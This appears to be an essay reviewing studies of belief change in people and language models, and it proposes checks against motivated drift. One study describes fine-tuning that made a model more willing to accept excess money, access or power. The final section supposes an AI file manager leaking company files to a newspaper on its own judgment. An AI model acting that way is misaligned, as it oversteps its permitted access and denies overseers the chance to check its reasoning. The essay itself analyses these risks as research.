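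### The opposite result in biochemistry

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same score in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* and found no entrenchment. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best protein, catalyst or chemical reaction among hundreds or thousands of combinations. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a few experiments and saw their results, which came from published data. A judge read the model's reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought each ingredient was to be part of the best combination.

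The slopes were negative in every round. The models' credences also moved more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, by the rule that Augenblick and Rabin applied to human forecasters. Both results mean the models overreacted to the data. They still overreacted when the researchers replaced the chemical names with generic labels or disguised the task as a choice among things like cars and birds.

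Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in how He and colleagues calculated the score. If a judge misreads a starting credence as too high, the recorded change will be too low, even if the model's opinion never moved. Random misreadings therefore push the slope below zero. In a simulation, a perfect Bayesian had a slope of −0.035 when small random errors were added to its credences, and a correction brought the slope back to about zero. The models' slopes were still negative after the correction. Random errors cannot explain the positive slopes in the earlier study, because they would have made those slopes look smaller than they were. A judge's knowledge of the ending could still explain them, because the errors it causes are not random.

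The two studies do not contradict each other. The models in the biochemical study received new results every round, while the models that showed entrenchment were reasoning about information they already had. A model might become more entrenched in an opinion when it has nothing new to consider, then abandon it too quickly when a new result arrives. But the studies also used different models and subjects, so they don't show whether the new data caused the difference in behavior. Despite its weaknesses, the study of forecasts and value questions is more relevant to judging an opinion that a model reached by thinking alone.

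A regression also cannot show that the first opinion caused the later one. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a model estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The researchers gave the model the same current data each time but changed the earlier estimate it saw. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 percentage points. Some influence is reasonable if the earlier estimate reflects facts that are missing from the current data. If it came from the same data, it adds no evidence about the patient.

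### Opinions that move with the conversation

A model's opinion can also change because of other text in its context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their opinions, gave them a task, and asked again. In one part of the study, a model debated another model for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and risky requests. In another, a model read long political works or researched political figures online, and the opinion questions came from surveys on issues such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of stated opinions that changed.

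| Model | After a debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The debates used different questions than the reading and research did, so the first column can't be compared with the others. Reading usually moved opinions towards the politics of the text. Research moved them less, perhaps because the research software kept only short excerpts and summaries.

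Most of these changes were responses to new text, so they are not cases of reflection. Debate combines both, because the model reads its opponent's arguments and also produces its own. The experiment never had a model think about a question alone for the same length of time, so the results do not show how much its own reasoning contributed.

New text can be a good reason to change an opinion, but it may not explain the changes in these experiments. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. Grok 4 still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers after reading conservative works, about as many as with the full text. A change of opinion on gun control is harder to defend as a response to evidence if the model read a book without its passages on gun control. It could still be defended, since a general argument for tradition bears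 on many policies, and the software that chose the sentences may have missed some relevant ones.

The opinion a model gives at the end of a long conversation may be due more to the conversation than to any thought about the question. A user can check by asking the same question in a new conversation.

A model's own text may have less effect on its stated values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote the instructions that guided them, and some of their stated values hardly changed. Through more than 100 rewrites, GPT-4o kept the values that all the models shared. The paper cautions that stable statements do not guarantee stable behaviour.

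*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) proposes a way to tell justified revision from drift and applies it to how well a model tracks a *user's* opinions over 10 to 50 simulated conversations. Its Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of conversations with new evidence in which the model noticeably changes its picture of the user's opinion, minus the same share for conversations without new evidence. When the models could look up earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and the small Llama-3 8B scored 0.19.

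Researchers could apply the index to a model's own opinions, but it would count every change without new evidence as a fault. Nadia's move from 6% to 50.7% would lower her score as much as wishful thinking would. The index suits cases where a model changes its opinion after a user merely repeats himself, because the repetition gives it no new argument to consider.

### Moral views and dispositions

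Reasoning before answering seems to have little effect on models' general moral outlook. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five leading models on 100 moral scenarios, with and without extended reasoning. The models labelled each answer with an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The share of answers under any label changed by at most five percentage points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

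Reasoning also doesn't make individual verdicts more stable. According to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the verdicts of four reasoning models still depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. One of them, QwQ-32B, kept writing "but wait" and returning to the alternatives, much as Fran did with Earhart. Long reasoning is no reason to trust a verdict that would have changed if the question had been worded differently.

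Reflection may do more to bring a model's actions into line with its judgments. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), two small models sometimes chose actions that conflicted with their stated moral judgments. Asking them to consider what was at stake before acting reduced the conflict more than a task of the same length unrelated to morality. This made the models more consistent, which is an improvement only if their judgments were sound.

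In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that reasoning had a much larger effect on behaviour. Kaplan trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, some of them subtly harmful, then asked each copy whether it would accept more money, access or power than its task required. The table shows how much less often these copies declined than a copy trained only on correct advice.

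| Share of harmful answers in training | Drop with reasoning off | Drop with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 15 points | 1 point |
| 75% | 30 points | 1 point |
| 90% | 36 points | 9 points |
| 100% | 43 points | 12 points |

The copy trained on 75% harmful answers looked almost unaffected when reasoning was on. With reasoning off, it was clearly more self-interested and gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned.

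A few sentences of reasoning removed most of the effect. In a separate run, the drop for this copy was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, the drop was 15 points, compared with 23 with nothing before the answer and 5 with the model's own reasoning. The content of the reasoning clearly mattered, but the effect of the dots is less certain.

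The model's reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers, so it did not seem to be reasoning its way to a selfish conclusion and then hiding it. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no examples of reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first. Reasoning may also give its original safety training a chance to take effect. Part of the gap arises because reasoning made every copy decline more often, which left less room for the copies to differ.

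In this experiment, the model's answers were better after reasoning, but its first answers showed more clearly what the new training had done. Kaplan recommends testing models with and without reasoning, because operators often shorten it or turn it off to save money. The results come from one small reasoning model, and larger ones may behave differently. If reasoning does restore a model's earlier training, the answers it reaches by reasoning are only as good as that training. A model that learned bad habits and was then briefly corrected might therefore behave worse after reasoning, but Kaplan did not test this.

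## Checks that separate insight from motivated drift

To tell insight from motivated drift, people need a check that an insight would usually pass and motivated drift would often fail. Checking whether their reasons are true is not enough, because all of Leila's reasons for expecting the café to succeed could be true even if her credence was 80% when it should have been 50%.

### Proofs and predictions

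Mathematics has the strongest check. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. The conjecture was that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. A four-dimensional sphere is like the surface of a ball, but specifying a position on it takes four coordinates instead of two. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches their points one to one, and the same smooth structure if some such map and its inverse are also smooth.

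GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to show how the two requirements differ. The function is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has an infinite slope at zero. A single map that fails this way proves little, because another map might succeed. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to find a space for which every map fails.

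The model also wrote its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The checker accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's standard axioms and leaves no step unproved. Suppose a topologist initially has 20% credence that the conjecture is false, and thinks an accepted disproof is 10,000 times as likely if the conjecture is false as if it is true. Her odds that it is false then rise from 1:4 to 2,500:1, and her credence to 99.96%.

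OpenAI's desire for a famous result is little reason to doubt the proof, because the checker applies the same rules whatever anyone hopes. A one-sided search is also less of a danger here than it was for Leila, because a valid proof stays valid whatever the search left out.

Lean checks a formal statement, so people still have to make sure that its definitions match what mathematicians mean. The Lean proof also covers only the existence of one such "exotic" sphere, not the further results in OpenAI's papers, such as the existence of infinitely many. The main paper reaches its conclusion by a different route, using tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to invent. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, is "very excited" about this route, but notes that it has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!"

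Outside mathematics, a person can test a new belief by making a prediction. If condensation caused the patch on Omar's ceiling, it should shrink when he runs a dehumidifier, whereas a leaking pipe would keep it wet. The result doesn't depend on his wish to avoid paying a plumber, but that wish may influence which prediction he chooses. If he predicts that the patch will grow on the next cold night, he will probably be right whatever the cause, because he has already seen that happen. He may also find an excuse if the patch does not shrink. He can guard against both problems by writing down in advance what he would expect to see under each explanation.

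### Testing one step by itself

When no outside check is available, a person can try to name the step that changed her mind and test it separately. Tom began to trust old memories more, and so came to favour the theory that the Japanese captured Earhart. He can ask whether he would trust equally old memories in a case that does not interest him, or look at cases where written records later confirmed or refuted such memories.

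Naming the step also lets a person compare the size of the change with its supposed cause. Suppose Leila says she is now 90% confident in the café because she remembered that the rent letter was for the shop next door. Dropping one unwelcome argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises her odds from even to 2 to 1, a credence of 67%. Something else must have produced the rest of the change, perhaps her pleasure at the discovery.

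However, people often name the wrong step, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. Ambardekar argues that reflection can still work, because a person can ask whether one claim is a good reason to believe another without knowing what moved her. Leila can therefore learn how much the rent letter supports the café even if she is wrong about why she feels so confident. The method works less well when a belief rests on dozens of small considerations, because the person may have chosen them selectively even if each is a good reason.

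### Starting again without the conclusion

A person can also set her conclusion aside and work through the question again. She cannot really forget it, but she can give the facts to a friend and ask what he thinks before telling him her own view.

Experiments on small language models suggest that a second opinion is more independent when the reviewer answers the question before seeing the first opinion. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), Qwen3-8B correctly answered 254 mathematics questions that another model, Ministral-8B, got wrong. It was still right on 253 of them after reviewing its own work, but on only 157 after reviewing Ministral's wrong answers.

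A user can have a language model review its work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it, but this seems to help less than one might hope. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares review in a new session with review in the original one, using a score that rises with real errors found and falls with false alarms. The new session scored 28.6% and the original 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a related experiment, a second round of review made the results worse and increased false alarms by 62%.

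A new session removes the earlier conclusion but not the habits of reasoning that led to it. Leila, too, will still want the café if she reconsiders it next week. A different thinker is less likely to have the same habits. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that a model reviewing its own answers made 6.6 rejections for every useful correction, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another family of models.

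### Why repeated answers count for less

Repeating the reasoning won't reveal a mistake that Leila makes every time. If she works through the question ten times and always decides to buy, she may feel more confident than she should.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this effect. They gave 15 small and medium-sized models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate, and collected about 2.5 million answers. They split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied from one answer to the next. The common part made up 90.6% of the variance for a typical model. Averaging 30 answers divides the other 9.4% by 30 and leaves the common part unchanged, so 90.9% of the variance remains.

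If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two answers, then N answers are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.906 for answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models.

| Answers averaged | Worth, if from the same model | Worth, if from different models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| 30 | 1.10 | 1.65 |
| No limit | 1.10 | 1.69 |

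Three rounds of debate reduced the disagreement within a team of models by 93% but hardly changed the error the models shared. Agreement after a discussion can therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement before it.

Other studies have found shared errors on questions with a fixed set of answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models acting as judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

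One person's successive judgments also share errors. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler in which people answered general-knowledge questions twice. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than one guess, and the benefit was larger if they waited three weeks before the second guess. But van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) found in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* that averaging many estimates from one person is hardly ever better than averaging two estimates from different people. Leila would therefore probably learn more from one conversation with her brother than from ten more evenings alone.

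### Looking for the opposite case

Leila can also look for reasons against the café as hard as she looked for reasons in favour. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this approach in two experiments, on how people judge new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This makes sense if biased people already think they are being fair, because telling them to be fair then gives them nothing new to do.

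*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of such methods, describes a version that Leila could use on any argument. When people asked themselves whether they would have thought as well of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion, they judged it with less bias. In another study, people became less overconfident about trivia after listing reasons their answers might be wrong.

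The method can fail if people overdo it. In *When debiasing backfires*, people who knew how an event had turned out listed ways it might have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found it difficult and became more inclined to think the actual outcome had been predictable. Those who listed two did not show this bias. Leila might likewise think of five good objections to the café, struggle to reach ten, and conclude that the café must be a good idea.

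Brief instructions may also be too weak to improve accuracy. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026), 293 people judged how likely a suspect was to be guilty. Telling them to try to disprove their own beliefs did not make their judgments of an innocent suspect more accurate. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports that making a second guess from the viewpoint of someone who disagrees helps mainly when first guesses tend to be far from the truth.

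The method may work simply because people split the difference between two views. That would improve the judgments of people who are too confident and worsen those of people who are rightly confident. The topologist should not move back towards 50% merely because she can imagine the conjecture being true. How far she or Leila changes her mind should depend on the reasons she finds for the opposing view.

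A whole profession can look harder for evidence on one side of a question than on the other. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that mathematicians had tried harder to prove a conjecture of Paul Erdős than to disprove it, largely because they agreed with him. An AI model then found a counterexample by a long and difficult route that few people would have followed without some sign that it would work. The experts' failure to find a counterexample had therefore been weaker evidence for the conjecture than it seemed.

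### When other people change their minds

If other competent people consider the same argument and change their minds in the same direction, that is some evidence that the argument is good. Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, explains why such changes can matter even to someone who does not know what prompted them. A person who used to share your view probably understands your reasons, and has since found them inadequate. This is evidence that you may have missed something and a reason to reconsider the question, but it is usually not enough to justify adopting the new view straight away.

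Woodard's main example is the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who criticized pragmatism and later became one of its best-known defenders. His change of mind counts for more because he knew the subject, explained his reasons in detail and had little to gain. Woodard gives less weight to changes that bring money or approval. A large personal sacrifice is a better sign of insight, though not a sure one, since people also give up a great deal to join cults.

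Even a one-way movement of opinion can mislead. When asked why pupils left other schools for the Epicureans but never left the Epicureans, the ancient sceptic Arcesilaus answered that a man can become a eunuch but a eunuch cannot become a man. People may likewise stay with a view because it is hard to leave.

Woodard also recommends checking whether people changed their minds independently. If five of Tom's friends come to believe that the Japanese captured Earhart after watching the same documentary, their errors will be correlated, like errors across a single model's answers. Agreement among five people who started from different views and used different sources would be better evidence. Tom should also ask how many people considered the same argument and were not persuaded, because those people are less likely to mention it.

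### A record of past changes

A person can find out how reliable her changes of mind are by recording her credence before and after each one, what caused it and, eventually, whether it proved correct. Leila could then compare the changes she welcomed with those she did not. If 9 of 10 unwelcome changes proved correct but only 5 of 10 welcome ones did, she should give less weight to the next welcome one, although ten cases of each kind are too few for precise figures. Even before she knows any outcomes, she can check whether her credences tend to move in a predictable direction, as the Martingale Score does for language models.

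A good record in one subject may not carry over to another. According to the debiasing review, weather professionals often claimed to be 100% certain of their answers to general-knowledge questions, which they would rarely do when forecasting. Language models show a similar difference between tasks. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on a task with objective answers, but only about 0.9 to 1.6 times as often on a subjective rating task. Even on the objective task, accuracy hardly changed.

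### A promise to the dead

Most of these checks are weaker for moral questions. Suppose Ines promised her grandfather she would keep his library together after his death. She now needs money, and after an evening's thought she concludes that promises to the dead are not binding, because nothing can harm a person who no longer exists.

She could use Lean to confirm that her conclusion follows from her premises, but not that the premises are true. She can't settle the matter by testing a prediction, and she has no record of settled moral questions. Moral philosophers may help her find objections, but their training does not protect them from every bias. The debiasing review cites a study in which the order of cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgments as much as other people's.

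She can still test the step that changed her mind. If nothing can harm the dead, spreading vicious lies about her grandfather would not harm him. If she thinks it would, she has to give up the premise or explain the difference. She can also imagine that her brother wants to sell something she asked him to keep after her death, and ask whether the argument seems as good. Finally, she can describe the case to people who do not know what she hopes to hear.

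If the argument survives all this, Ines has reason to become more confident in it. But a false moral argument could easily survive too, so her odds should change far less than the topologist's. She should be especially careful because the conclusion would let her sell the books.

### Believing now and acting later

Ines can come to think that the promise probably does not bind her and still keep the library while she looks for objections to her argument. If she then changes her mind back, she will have lost little by waiting, but she could not undo a sale to fifty different buyers.

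The value of waiting depends on what a person can learn in the meantime. Suppose that buying the café would gain Leila £50,000 if it makes a profit and lose her £200,000 if it does not. If her credence that it will make a profit is 80%, her expected gain is zero. She can pay £2,000 to postpone the decision by a month, during which her brother and an accountant would spot three out of four bad purchases and never reject a good one.

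| Credence in a profit | Expected result of buying now | Expected result of waiting for the check |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | £0 | +£28,000 |
| 50% | −£75,000 | −£2,000 |

Waiting is better by her own estimate, and much better if motivated thinking has raised that estimate from 50% to 80%. If nobody checks anything while she waits, she would be paying £2,000 for nothing. She should therefore decide what to find out and when to stop waiting. Setting this rule before she has a conclusion she likes may help. The debiasing review reports that employees saved more than three times as much under a scheme that had them commit in advance, though saving money is a different problem from judging an argument.

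Delay also lets existing errors continue. A slave owner might become convinced, by thinking alone, that slavery is wrong. Freeing people is drastic and he may be unable to reverse it, so under a simple rule against drastic action, he should wait. But the people he enslaves would lose another month of freedom for every month he waited. He also profits from the delay, so his wish to wait deserves the same suspicion as Ines's wish to sell. Any reasonable rule must account for the harm that continues during the delay, especially when other people suffer it. Waiting makes most sense when it does little harm, when acting could do great and permanent harm, and when someone will use the time to check.

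These considerations also apply to AI systems that can act. Suppose a model that manages a company's files concludes through reasoning that the company is committing fraud and that the model should send the files to a newspaper. It could instead report its suspicion to someone with authority to investigate and leave the files where they are. The model may have misunderstood an innocent transaction, or a user may have planted documents to mislead it.

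An AI system has a further reason for caution, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. An employee persuaded by a bad argument might leak one company's files, but a model used by a thousand companies might leak files from many of them. Asking other copies whether they agree would be a poor safeguard, since the same argument would probably persuade them too.

The objection about persistent error applies here too. If the model is right and the person who receives its report is part of the fraud, the fraud will continue. Letting the model report to an independent auditor would reduce this risk, but the auditor could also be slow, careless or wrong. Delay would then do harm, which the system's designers should weigh against the harm many copies could do by acting on the same mistake.
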